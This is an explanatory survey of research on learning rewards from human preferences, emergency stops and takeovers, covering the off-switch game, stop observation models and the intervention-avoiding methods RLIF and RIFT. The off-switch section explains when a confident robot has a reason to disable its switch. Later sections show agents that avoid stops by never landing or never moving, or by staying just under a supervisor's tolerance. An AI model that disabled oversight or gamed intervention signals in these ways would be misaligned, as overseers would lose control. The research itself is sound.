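Adding up the points is what the standard method assumes. Researchers call the total reward inside a clip its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people instead judge how far a clip departs from good decisions. Write V\*(s) for the best return available from state s, and Q\*(s, a) for the best return available after taking action a there. The regret of a clip is

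regret = Σ (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the steps of the clip. Each term is the return that one action threw away, and it is zero if no better action was available. (This is regret for the actions in a clip, not the regret of a robot that acts on a wrong reward.) The regret model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each clip's return with minus its regret. When nothing depends on chance, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving

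−regret = reward in the clip + V\*(last state) − V\*(first state).

A clip therefore gets credit for leaving the machine in a good position.

The two models can predict opposite answers. For example, a delivery van might lose 1 for every move, gain 1 for every coin it collects and gain 50 when it reaches its destination, five moves away. The best return from its starting point is 45. In one clip, the van makes two moves away from the destination and collects a coin on each. In the other, it makes two moves towards the destination and collects nothing.

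| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best return afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the destination, two coins | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Towards the destination, no coins | −2 | 47 | 0 |

At β = 1, the partial-return model predicts that 88% of people will prefer the first clip, and the regret model predicts that 88% will prefer the second. Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends just before the crash, so it contains no penalty. In the other clip, a car escapes a crash with a scrape, which carries a penalty. The partial-return model predicts that most people will prefer the clip of the car that is about to crash.

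The models give the same result if both trajectories begin in the same state and run to the end of the task, and nothing depends on chance. The numbers for the rug are the same under either model for this reason. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore has its simulated people compare full trajectories, because answers based on the partial returns of clips would not resemble human ones. But comparing full trajectories makes it harder to tell which steps led to the choice.

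### The evidence from human subjects

Knox and colleagues tested both models on a delivery game with a 10-by-10 grid. They taught participants the rewards as sums of money, let them practise, and asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing those who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing.

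The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, and 0.62 to about 54%. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the data include answers of "same", on which no model can have a loss below 0.69. In a more direct test, with the difference in partial return held fixed, people still tended to prefer the clip with the larger gain in state value (correlations of at least 0.3), which the partial-return model can't explain.

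The choice of model also affected the learned rewards, mainly when data were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the partial-return model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than acting at random without them.

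*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) offers an explanation for why the standard method works as well as it does, even if people don't judge by partial return. When people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, the number it learns for each step is the optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). This is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action, so a machine that always takes the highest-scoring action behaves optimally. But the advantage depends on the surroundings as well as on what the person wants, so a robot that learned advantages in the rug room could be badly wrong once somebody moved the sofa. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) uses the regret model to learn a policy directly from comparisons. This is efficient, but it produces no explicit reward function to apply in a new room.

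### When the person is wrong about what comes next

The regret model also has a weakness, since it assumes that the person can recognise the best action. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid as quickly as possible. The person prefers a clip in which the robot moves left, because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps round and that the robot will reappear near the treasure. A learner that assumes the person knows the map will infer that there is something valuable on the left.

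They propose scoring a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward in the clip plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. The algorithm learns this estimate along with the reward, so the mistake about the map ends up in the estimate and the reward stays correct. Their method also recovers a suitable reward if people judge by partial return, whereas a learner that assumes partial return generally fails when people judge by bootstrapped return. This is a good argument for using the model as a default, but their evidence that people actually choose this way is weaker. They cite Christiano and colleagues' observation that learned rewards included credit for behaviour that usually comes before a reward. But that observation came from runs with 1,400 simulated answers, which depended only on the reward inside each clip.

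What happens after a clip ends also depends on how competent the machine is. A short route along a cliff edge is a good choice only for a skilled driver. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people take this into account. Before comparing 15 pairs of driving videos, some participants watched the car drive well and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. Each group had 46 people after exclusions. Those who had seen the crash chose the more cautious clips more often (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video beforehand.

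In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues also varied how often the agent slipped and how often the simulated person expected it to slip. Results were usually best when the person's expectations were accurate. When the agent slipped half the time, its average return was −7.36 if the person expected this and −8.45 if the person expected it never to slip. When it slipped 10% of the time, however, a person who expected no slips gave more useful answers than one with accurate expectations.

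Newer proposals also account for what people expect to happen after the clip ends. *SP3O* (2026) places its model between partial return and regret, arguing that people can extrapolate from a clip without knowing the best possible behaviour. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a language model's unfinished reasoning by how they expect it to continue.

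### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can change how people answer instead of finding a better model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game, steering some groups towards partial return and others towards regret.

| What they changed | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
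|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught it in one game and tested in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant |

Displaying the numbers requires the designer to already know the reward, so it isn't practical. Rewording the question takes almost no effort. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". The effects were small and sometimes unexpected. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, a question meant to draw attention to where the van ended up moved people significantly towards regret instead.

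Most of these changes also led to better learned rewards. The main exception was teaching people to calculate partial return, which made their answers fit that model better but produced comparatively poor rewards in the same game. In the test with a second game, untrained people's answers fitted the regret model better than trained people's answers fitted partial return. Regret therefore looks like the better assumption for clips, at least in games simple enough for people to recognise a good decision. But most of this evidence comes from games without chance, where a good decision and a good expected outcome are the same thing, so it can't show whether people were judging decisions or expected outcomes.

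## Learning from an emergency stop: three observation models

People give demonstrations and answer comparisons to teach the robot, but they press a stop button to make it stop. The press still depends on what they want, so it is evidence about the reward. A robot that ignores this evidence may head for the same accident once somebody switches it back on.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a game with one robot, one person and one decision. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

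A person who never errs presses the switch only when U is negative. Waiting therefore has value U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is never worse than acting at once or switching off. Suppose the robot near the rug plans to take route B, across the rug to the goal. B is worth −1 to the person under H1, 2 under H2 and −3 under H3, and the robot considers all three hypotheses equally likely.

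| What the robot does | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Crosses the rug at once | −0.67 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits for a person who never errs | 0.67 |
| Waits for a person with β = 1 | 0.45 |
| Waits for a person who presses at random | −0.33 |

The last row shows that the switch is useful only if the person's decision depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a press with a lightning strike, which also turns the robot off but is no evidence about what anybody wants. When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

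σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(override).

The slope is how quickly the chance that the person allows the action rises with U, and an override is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person's decisions had no more to do with U than lightning does. The advantage disappears if the robot is too sure of itself or the person is too erratic. For example, a robot certain of H2 expects 2 from crossing at once but only 1.76 from waiting for a person with β = 1, so it has a reason to disable its switch. Sometimes this is the right conclusion, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. (Their own noise parameter is also called β but runs the other way, with 0 for a perfectly rational person.)

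*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that estimates the person's preferences with a machine-learning model. It again finds that the robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational, and that with a less rational person, the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

The game has only one action, so the person must have objected to that one. A real run has many steps, and the robot has to work out which of them led the person to press the stop button. Jeon and colleagues noted in 2020 that earlier work hadn't spelled out how to learn a reward from being switched off. At least three models now describe how.

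### Stop or continue

In Jeon and colleagues' model, a stop is a comparison between the run the robot had planned and the halted run, padded to the same length by having the robot stay where it is. The choice rule is therefore

P(stop | w) = exp(β · G(halted)) / (exp(β · G(halted)) + exp(β · G(planned))).

Suppose the person stops route B before the robot reaches the rug, so the halted run counts as C and has a return of 0 under every candidate. At β = 1:

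| Candidate (goal, rug) | Return of B | Likelihood of the stop | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 (2, −3), true | −1 | 0.731 | 0.41 |
| H2 (2, 0) | 2 | 0.119 | 0.07 |
| H3 (0, −3) | −3 | 0.953 | 0.53 |

The stop nearly rules out H2, because a person who didn't mind the rug would have had little reason to stop a robot on its way to the goal. It is stronger evidence against H2 than the answer "A over B", which left H2 with a probability of 0.21. But the stop can't show that the goal matters. H3, under which the goal is worth nothing, ends up more probable than H1, because a person who wants the goal reached gives something up by pressing the button.

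The steps before the press are the same in both runs, so their rewards cancel and the stop is evidence only about what the robot was going to do next. This makes sense if the person saw an accident coming. But if the robot had already scratched a table and the person was slow to react, the model attributes the press to the harmless steps the robot would have taken next.

The model also assumes that the person knows the robot's plan. Suppose the robot was about to turn and take route A, round the rug, but the person thought it was heading straight across and pressed the button. If the robot compares the halted run with its actual plan, it gets posteriors of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.68, and concludes that the person probably doesn't care about the goal. If it instead used the run the person expected, it would get the figures in the table above. Jeon and colleagues do something similar for punishment,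 assuming that a person who punishes a robot preferred the run they had expected to the one they saw. To do this for a stop, the robot would have to estimate what the person expected.

The person may also have more than two options. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it or tell it what to do. They call this choice of feedback type a meta-choice. If the person could have used a joystick to steer the robot round the rug, we can add route A to the choice set. The posteriors become 0.17, 0.10 and 0.73, because a person who wanted the goal would probably have steered. Adding the option is reasonable when the person had time to think. In an emergency, people may press the button because it is quickest, and then the extra option makes the estimate worse.

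### A choice of stopping time

Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person can see the whole planned run and picks the best moment to end it. The choice set contains every possible stopping time, and the probability of choosing time t is

P(t | w) = exp(β · G(first t steps)) / Σ exp(β · G(first k steps)),

where the sum runs over all stopping times k. Choosing the last one means letting the run finish. The run ends at the stop, with no padding.

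As an example, a four-step plan has rewards of 1, 1, −3 and 1, and the person can end it after any step. Stopping after steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives returns of 1, 2, −1 and 0, respectively, so the best choice is to stop after step 2, just before the reward of −3. The table gives the probability of each choice at β = 1, before and after adding 1 to every step's reward.

| Stop after | Return | Probability | Return with 1 added per step | Probability |
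|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Step 2 | 2 | 0.64 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Step 3 | −1 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Step 4 (run finishes) | 0 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.44 |

Adding the constant changes the prediction because the options have different lengths. A run that ends after two steps gains 2, while the full run gains 4. The model predicts that the person will never stop the robot if the constant is large enough, and that they will stop it immediately if the constant is negative enough.

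Adding the same constant does not change the probability of a stop in the stop-or-continue model. If standing still is worth 0, the run halted after step 2 has a return of 2 and the full run has a return of 0, so the probability of a stop is 0.88. With 1 added to every step, including the two steps of standing still, the returns are 6 and 4. The difference is still 2, so the probability is still 0.88.

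This matters when a robot combines stops with comparisons. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the constant, so Christiano and colleagues could shift their learned scores to average zero. Using those scores in the stopping-time model would make its predictions depend on this arbitrary shift. The constant has to be set another way, for example by estimating it from the stops or by defining the reward of a switched-off robot as exactly 0 per step.

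Padding avoids this problem but requires a value for standing still. In the four-step example, if standing still is worth −1 per step instead of 0, the probability of a stop falls from 0.88 to 0.50. Jeon and colleagues' rule is that the robot stays in its current position, so the value depends on where it halted, which can give absurd results. Suppose, ignoring the goal, that each step on the rug has a reward of −3. The person reacts late and halts the robot on the rug with eight steps left, when the plan would have taken it off the rug after one more. From then on, the padded run has a total reward of −24 and the planned run has −3. Under the model, a person who cares about the rug would press the button less than once in a billion times, and a person who doesn't care would press it half the time. The robot would conclude that the person doesn't mind the rug, although they pressed the button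 to protect it.

In reality, somebody would probably pick the robot up after the stop. A modeller can allow for this by giving every later step a reward of 0, wherever the robot is, but a constant added to the rewards of the other steps then no longer cancels. The stopping-time model implicitly assumes the same zero reward, because ending a run is equivalent to earning 0 for the rest of it.

### A hazard that grows with mistakes

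Baur and colleagues model a supervisor who loses patience. At each step the robot's action has a loss, Δ, which is the value it gives up compared with the best available action. The regret model adds up the same losses when people compare clips. The supervisor remembers past losses, but each one fades by a factor ρ per step. The chance of a stop at step τ, if the run has got that far, is

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · Σ ρ^(τ−t) · Δ(t)),

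where the sum runs over all steps t up to and including τ. Statisticians call h the hazard. A larger λ means a less forgiving supervisor. To find the probability that the stop comes at a particular step, multiply the hazard there by the chance that the run survived every earlier step.

With losses of 0, 0, 1 and 2, λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, the calculation goes as follows.

| Step | Loss | Remembered loss | Hazard | Probability that the stop comes here |
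|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 | 0.75 | 0.61 × 0.75 = 0.46 |

The remaining 0.15 is the probability that the person never presses the button. Baur and colleagues treat such a run as right-censored, a term from medical statistics for a patient still alive when the study ends. The robot learns that no stop came within those four steps, but not whether one would have come at the fifth.

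Memory allows for slow reactions. If the robot makes one mistake with a loss of 1 and then behaves perfectly for a long time, the person still eventually stops it with probability 0.92, so a stop can be partly attributed to a mistake made several steps earlier. With ρ = 0.1, the probability is only 0.43, and most of those stops come immediately. Baur and colleagues used ρ = 0.1 in their simulations, so their supervisors forgot almost everything within a step or two.

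The hazard model has the opposite weakness to the stop-or-continue model, because it can't account for a person who stops the robot in anticipation of a loss. Suppose the robot is heading for the rug but could still turn round and take route A without loss. The hazard is zero under all three candidates because the robot hasn't lost anything yet, so the model gives a stop at that moment zero probability. If the person presses anyway, Bayes' rule fails because it has to divide zero by zero. If the person instead presses just after the robot touches the rug, the loss is 3 under H1 and H3 and 0 under H2, and the posteriors are 0.50, 0 and 0.50. One press has eliminated H2, so an accidental press could permanently eliminate the true reward. Adding a small constant chance of a stop at every step would fix both problems.

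Under the hazard model, however, a stop can give information about the goal. Suppose the robot stands still until it is too late to reach the goal. It loses 2 under H1 and H2 and nothing under H3, so a stop at that point rules out H3. Under the stop-or-continue model, the same stop gives no information, because the robot stands still in both the halted run and the planned run. This case may be common. In *Q-OIL*'s study of real takeovers, robots made less progress just before people intervened than at other times.

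### Foresight and blame

The table below compares what the models assume. The row on indifference describes a person to whom every possible run is worth the same.

| | Stop or continue | Choice of stopping time | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person has to know | The rest of the robot's plan | The whole plan | The best action in each state so far |
| Which steps a stop is evidence about | Those still to come | Those still to come, and those the person let happen | Those already taken |
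| What an unstopped run suggests | It was better than standing still | It was better than any shorter version | The robot made few or small mistakes |
| How often an indifferent person presses | Half the time | 75% of four-step runs, 99% of 100-step runs | Never |

The row on indifference matters because the stopping-time model treats letting the run finish as only one option among many, so the longer the run, the less likely it is to finish uninterrupted under the model. Recording the same run as 100 steps instead of four would raise the predicted probability that an indifferent person stops it from 75% to 99%. In practice, most people who don't care what a robot does will leave it alone, as the hazard model predicts.

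None of this shows which model describes people best. Ghosal and colleagues tested stops only in simulation, and their user study covered demonstrations and comparisons. Baur and colleagues generated their stops from the same hazard formula that their method assumes. Without better evidence, the choice depends on the situation. The stop-or-continue model suits a robot that displays its planned path to an attentive operator. The hazard model suits a supervisor who can't see the plan and reacts to what the robot has done.

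In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) assigned blame more simply. They trained a small car whose supervisor could take over the controls. Their method labels the last few steps before a takeover "bad" and the earlier ones "good enough", then learns a score for each action that puts the two groups on opposite sides of a threshold. They labelled the last 15 steps bad, which was about three metres of driving. They chose 15 because the car's controller planned 15 steps ahead, and the car had usually been heading for the bad state for about that long, much longer than the supervisor's reaction time.

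Spencer and colleagues also prove that such labels can be enough without data on how the person drives, so a robot could learn from emergency stops alone. It would learn to stay within the region the person tolerates, nearly as well as its type of controller allows. This is less than learning a reward, and *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) warns that avoiding interventions may not be enough to determine the desired behaviour.

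### When silence is evidence

In the off-switch game, the robot learns as much from a person who lets it go ahead as from one who presses the switch. People collecting data can easily forget this, because only a stop creates a record.

Suppose the robot takes route B ten times. A person with the true reward, H1, and β = 1 will stop it about seven times and let it cross about three times. If the robot learns only from the seven stops, it gives H1 a probability of 0.14 and H3 a probability of 0.86, and more stops would make the error worse. If it also counts the three runs without a stop, the probability of H1 rises to 0.97. A person who cared only about the rug would hardly ever have let the robot cross, so those three runs are evidence that the person also cares about the goal.

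The robot also learns from a good run that the person doesn't stop. If the person stops B once and then lets the robot complete route A, the posteriors are 0.53, 0.09 and 0.39. H1 is now the most likely hypothesis, and its probability is slightly higher than the 0.48 it had after a demonstration of A.

How much silence is worth depends on how hard it is to intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model this for takeovers. In their model the person can't see the robot's next action, so they decide on the basis of what they expect it to do. The probability that they take over is

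Φ(Q(s, person's action) − E[Q(s, robot's expected action)] − c),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of intervening. Their example is a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is made of glass than if it is plastic, because the expected loss is greater.

Under the formula, silence is weaker evidence when stopping the robot takes more effort. For example, a person might expect one robot to do as well as they would and another to do worse by 2. If c = 0, silence is 22 times as likely for the first robot as for the second. If c = 2, it is only about twice as likely, and if c = 4, it is almost equally likely for both. Silence is therefore strong evidence when the person has a finger on the button, but weak evidence when they would have to cross the room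 to press it.

Korkmaz and Bıyık train one network to predict what the person expects of the robot and another to act as the person would. After 15 training episodes, their method matched or beat methods that ignored silence or used it more crudely on four simulated tasks. However, the simulated people intervened according to the formula the method assumes, which gave it an advantage.

Spencer and colleagues' experiment with a real car and a human supervisor is a fairer test, though a small one. They compared their method with HG-DAgger, which learns only from what the person does after taking over. HG-DAgger needed less human driving to learn to take a corner without crashing (223 samples against 311), but it weaved and drove jerkily, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217 against 0.0135 for their method. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from recoveries, whereas their method had also learned from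 the smooth stretches where the supervisor did not intervene.

All these methods assume that somebody was watching. To relax this assumption, let a be the probability that the person was watching and could have reached the button. Then

P(silence | w) = (1 − a) + a · P(silence | w, watching).

The table applies this to one silent run of route B under the stop-or-continue model.

| Probability that the person was watching | H1 (true) | H2 | H3 |
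|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the robot crosses the rug three times at night while the owner is asleep, and assumes the owner is watching, it will be 97% sure that the owner doesn't mind. A stop doesn't cause this error, because a press shows that somebody was there. The probability of a stop is a · P(stop | w, watching), where a is the probability that the owner is watching. Since a is the same for every candidate w, it cancels in Bayes' rule.

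A person who is watching may still be reluctant to intervene. Spencer and colleagues varied how bad the driving had to get before a simulated supervisor took over. A very tolerant supervisor almost never intervened, and the car failed to learn because the method labelled nearly everything the car did as good enough. A very strict supervisor required more expert driving and kept the car out of the situations it needed to learn from. In a separate test on a racing game, the car's performance levelled off when the supervisor judged similar situations inconsistently, however much data the car collected.

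People also mean different things by silence, at least when they can approve as well as object. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 people to watch videos of Pac-Man and press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The participants stayed silent about 30% of the time. Roberts (2014) describes some trainers who use silence to mean that an action was correct and others who use it to mean that it was wrong, and reports that interpreting silence accurately can make learning much faster.

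Telling people how the machine will interpret silence doesn't necessarily help. On one of Cederborg and colleagues' two boards, a learner averaged 354 points with no teacher and 413 with feedback from people who had no instructions about silence. The average was 410 when the researchers told people that silence would count as disapproval, and 371 when they said it would count as approval, which removed most of the benefit of having a teacher. A stop button is less ambiguous, since it has no key for approval and silence can't easily mean "wrong". But interpreting silence still requires knowing whether anyone was watching, which is simplest to record during the run.

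## When people actually stop a robot, and what avoiding stops teaches it

The observation models for stops differ in whether they assume people react to what the robot is about to do or, as in the hazard model, to mistakes it has already made. Two studies from 2026 examined when real people stepped in, though in both, people corrected the robot rather than just stopping it.

### People step in when progress stalls

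For *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues ran a pilot study in which eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three object-handling tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps of data. Participants watched the arm through two camera views and could take control with a 3D mouse. To judge the arm's behavior at each step, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value function V\*, which is higher when fewer steps remain to the goal.

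People didn't seem to react to single bad actions. Relative to the best action available, the robot's action was about as good when people intervened as at other times. The difference lay in the robot's progress over a longer stretch. Write V\*(t) for the value of the state at step t. The change over the previous k steps, V\*(t) − V\*(t − k), was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task. The researchers turned this into a simple model of a supervisor:

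P(intervene at step t) = α if V\*(t) − V\*(t − k) < δ, and β otherwise.

They set α and β from how often the participants intervened, then searched for the k and δ that best predicted when they did.

This model is close to the hazard model. Suppose transitions are deterministic and each step gives a reward of −1 until the task is done. The best action then raises V\* by 1, and an action with loss Δ raises it by 1 − Δ. Progress over k steps is therefore k minus the total loss over those steps, so too little progress is the same as too much accumulated loss.

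Which robot is more likely to be stopped depends on how long the supervisor remembers its losses. A robot that dithers for five steps loses 1 at each step, while a robot that takes one step backwards and then carries on loses 2 once. With a short memory (ρ = 0.1, the value in Baur and colleagues' simulations), the remembered loss for the dithering robot never exceeds about 1.1, so the single backward step is more likely to provoke a stop. With a longer memory (ρ = 0.9), the dithering robot's remembered loss reaches 4.1 by the fifth step, so that robot is more likely to be stopped. The participants' behaviour fits the longer memory better.

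Teegavarapu and colleagues then tested how well three models predicted interventions in held-out data. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the model predicted.

| Model of the supervisor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes at random, as often as people did | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Reacts to a single bad action | 0.11 | 0.45 |
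| Reacts to stalled progress | 0.18 | 0.61 |

The progress model ranked first, but it still predicted about three and a half interventions for every real one, so it is a poor guide to exactly when somebody will step in.

The progress model did much better at ranking algorithms. Four people supervised the training of six learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress model produced the same ranking, a rank correlation of 1.0. The other two models agreed less well with the human results, and the single-action model overestimated HG-DAgger, which copies what people do after taking over. This matters because researchers usually develop such algorithms with simulated supervisors.

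However, six algorithms on two tasks is a small test. Also, according to the paper, the pilot participants intervened when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do so, the main finding is partly a result of the instructions.

### What the moments before a correction reveal

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used a larger dataset of 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a real robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The researchers turned each correction into a set of comparisons and trained a network to assign values that agreed with those comparisons.

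Some comparisons used only the robot's behaviour before the interruption. One version assumed that each moment was worse than the one before, and another assumed that the value rose to a peak and then fell. Other comparisons used the correction itself and assumed that the person's path was better than the robot's planned path. Wang and Fitzgerald made this comparison either once for the whole path or separately at 30 matching points.

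They tested the networks on two tasks. The first was to infer the person's goal from among about 2,500 possible positions, with error measured as KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The second was to predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in.

| Comparisons used for training | Error in the goal | Error in the forecast (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Before: value falls steadily | 0.159 | 0.94 |
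| Before: value peaks, then falls | 0.239 | 1.11 |
| After: correction against plan, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| After: correction against plan, as a whole | 0.703 | 1.12 |

The behaviour before the interruption gave the best forecasts, and the correction gave the best estimate of the goal. A model that combined the best version of each did well on both tests, but it did not significantly outperform the better single source on either.

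When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the values leading up to an interruption, five of the six models they tested made worse forecasts, so those forecasts depended on how the value changed and not just on how low it was. This agrees with the pilot study for *Q-OIL*. Most of the models also worked about as well for people whose corrections they had never seen.

Two things limit the forecasts' practical use. Every run in the dataset ended in a correction, so the networks learned when people intervene but not whether they will. The researchers also gave the networks the true goal, both in training and when forecasting, whereas a robot in somebody's home would need to learn that goal.

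### From takeovers to a stop button

After a pure stop, the robot can learn only from its behaviour before the interruption. Wang and Fitzgerald's results suggest that this behaviour is still informative, since the steadily falling version located the goal with an error of 0.159 without using the correction. The point-by-point correction halved that error, but a robot with only a stop button would not receive one.

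The finding about stalled progress may carry over less well to emergency stops. A person can finish the task by taking over from a stalled robot, but not by stopping it, so someone with only a stop button has less reason to intervene in a stall, except to save time or power. A larger share of their stops should come from fear of damage. In the *Q-OIL* simulation, nothing could break and no one could get hurt, so it can't show how people react to danger. The result that carries over best is probably that people respond to what has happened over a stretch of time, which is a reason not to attribute a stop entirely to the last action.

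The same data also show why it might be better for a robot to learn from the timing of a takeover and ignore the correction. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps from the goal the robot would be after each human action. Actions during takeovers left 3.2 times as many steps as the best action would have, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from success than it was when they began.

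### Treating every stop as a penalty

The simplest way to use the timing is to skip the observation model and penalise the robot whenever somebody intervenes. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of −1 to the step just before each intervention and 0 to every other step, then trains the robot by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the total. The person may also take over for a few steps, but the method doesn't assume they do it well.

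Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment. A car that tries to avoid interventions learns not to get into that position. (They credit Kahn and colleagues with a similar idea in 2020, a navigation robot that learned to predict where a person would halt it and then avoided those places.)

Luo and colleagues tested the method with simulated supervisors of varying skill. The table shows average scores, where 100 is the score of a reference expert.

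| Task | RLIF, supervisor reacts to bad actions | RLIF, supervisor intervenes at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Two-legged walking | 104 | 67 | 37 |
| One-legged hopping | 109 | 91 | 49 |

Well-timed interventions clearly helped, but random interventions also did well in the hopping task, so something other than timing accounts for part of the success. In tests on a real arm with a human operator, the method learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in 20 minutes, with a success rate of 100%, and to unfold a cloth, with a success rate of 95%. But in the four-person comparison for *Q-OIL*, it failed to learn either task in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed.

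Luo and colleagues assume that the supervisor tolerates any action whose value is within some margin δ of the supervisor's own choice. They prove that the robot ends up nearly as good as the better of two policies, the one the supervisor uses to judge the robot and the one they use when they take over. It falls short by at most δ · ε / (1 − γ), where ε measures how often the robot departs from those policies. A robot could lose slightly less than δ at every step without provoking an intervention, and at γ = 0.99 this adds up to almost 100δ. The guarantee therefore weakens as the supervisor becomes more tolerant.

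Even when the method works, it learns which actions make this person step in, rather than the reward the person has in mind. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık objects that a uniform penalty discards information about how the person corrected the robot and what they wanted.

In the rug example, suppose the person always stops the robot when it heads for the rug and otherwise leaves it alone. Routes B and D cross the rug, so each earns a penalty of −1. Route A, which goes round the rug to the goal, and C, staying put, both earn 0. Under the penalties alone, a robot that never moves gets the best possible score. The stop-or-continue model learns more from the same feedback because it also counts the uninterrupted runs of A as evidence that the person wants the robot to reach the goal.

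### The lander that never lands

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa explain when this problem is serious. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Mixing two policies mixes these frequencies, so the achievable combinations form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. The stop rate is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so it always reaches its minimum at a corner, along an edge or across a whole face of the polytope.

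In the rug example, the solid is a tetrahedron with one corner for each trajectory. Each point in it represents a robot that takes each trajectory with some probability. The stop rate is the probability of B plus the probability of D, so it is zero along the edge from A to C. The person never stops a robot on that edge, but the average return under H1, the true reward, varies from 2 at one end to 0 at the other.

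How much of the solid remains depends on which actions the supervisor stops. Only the best policy remains if the person stops every action except the best one, but almost all of the solid remains if they object to only one action in one state. Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisors compared the robot's action with a better one in every state, which helps explain their good results.

Pronovost and colleagues tested a less demanding supervisor in Lunar Lander, who intervened only when the spacecraft descended too fast near the ground. An agent could avoid intervention by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. The agents trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

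Nothing in RLIF's training favors landing over other ways of avoiding a stop. The training includes a small bonus for acting randomly, to encourage exploration. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as this bonus becomes very small, the result is the same as training with zero reward everywhere and ruling out every action that makes a stop unavoidable. Training therefore produces the most random policy that avoids stops.

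### Staying close to a policy that knows the task

Their remedy, RIFT, starts from a policy that already has some idea of the task and penalises the robot for departing from it. Training maximises the expected discounted sum of

−stop(s, a) − ω · D(s),

where stop(s, a) is the probability that the person stops the robot after action a in state s. D(s) measures how far the new policy's action probabilities in that state are from the starting policy's, and ω sets the price of each departure.

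Training this way can't increase the stop rate. Let S be a policy's stop rate and D its average distance from the starting policy, so D is zero for the starting policy. Training finds the policy with the lowest S + ωD. That policy's total can't exceed the starting policy's total, which is the starting stop rate. Since D is never negative, the new stop rate can't exceed the starting one.

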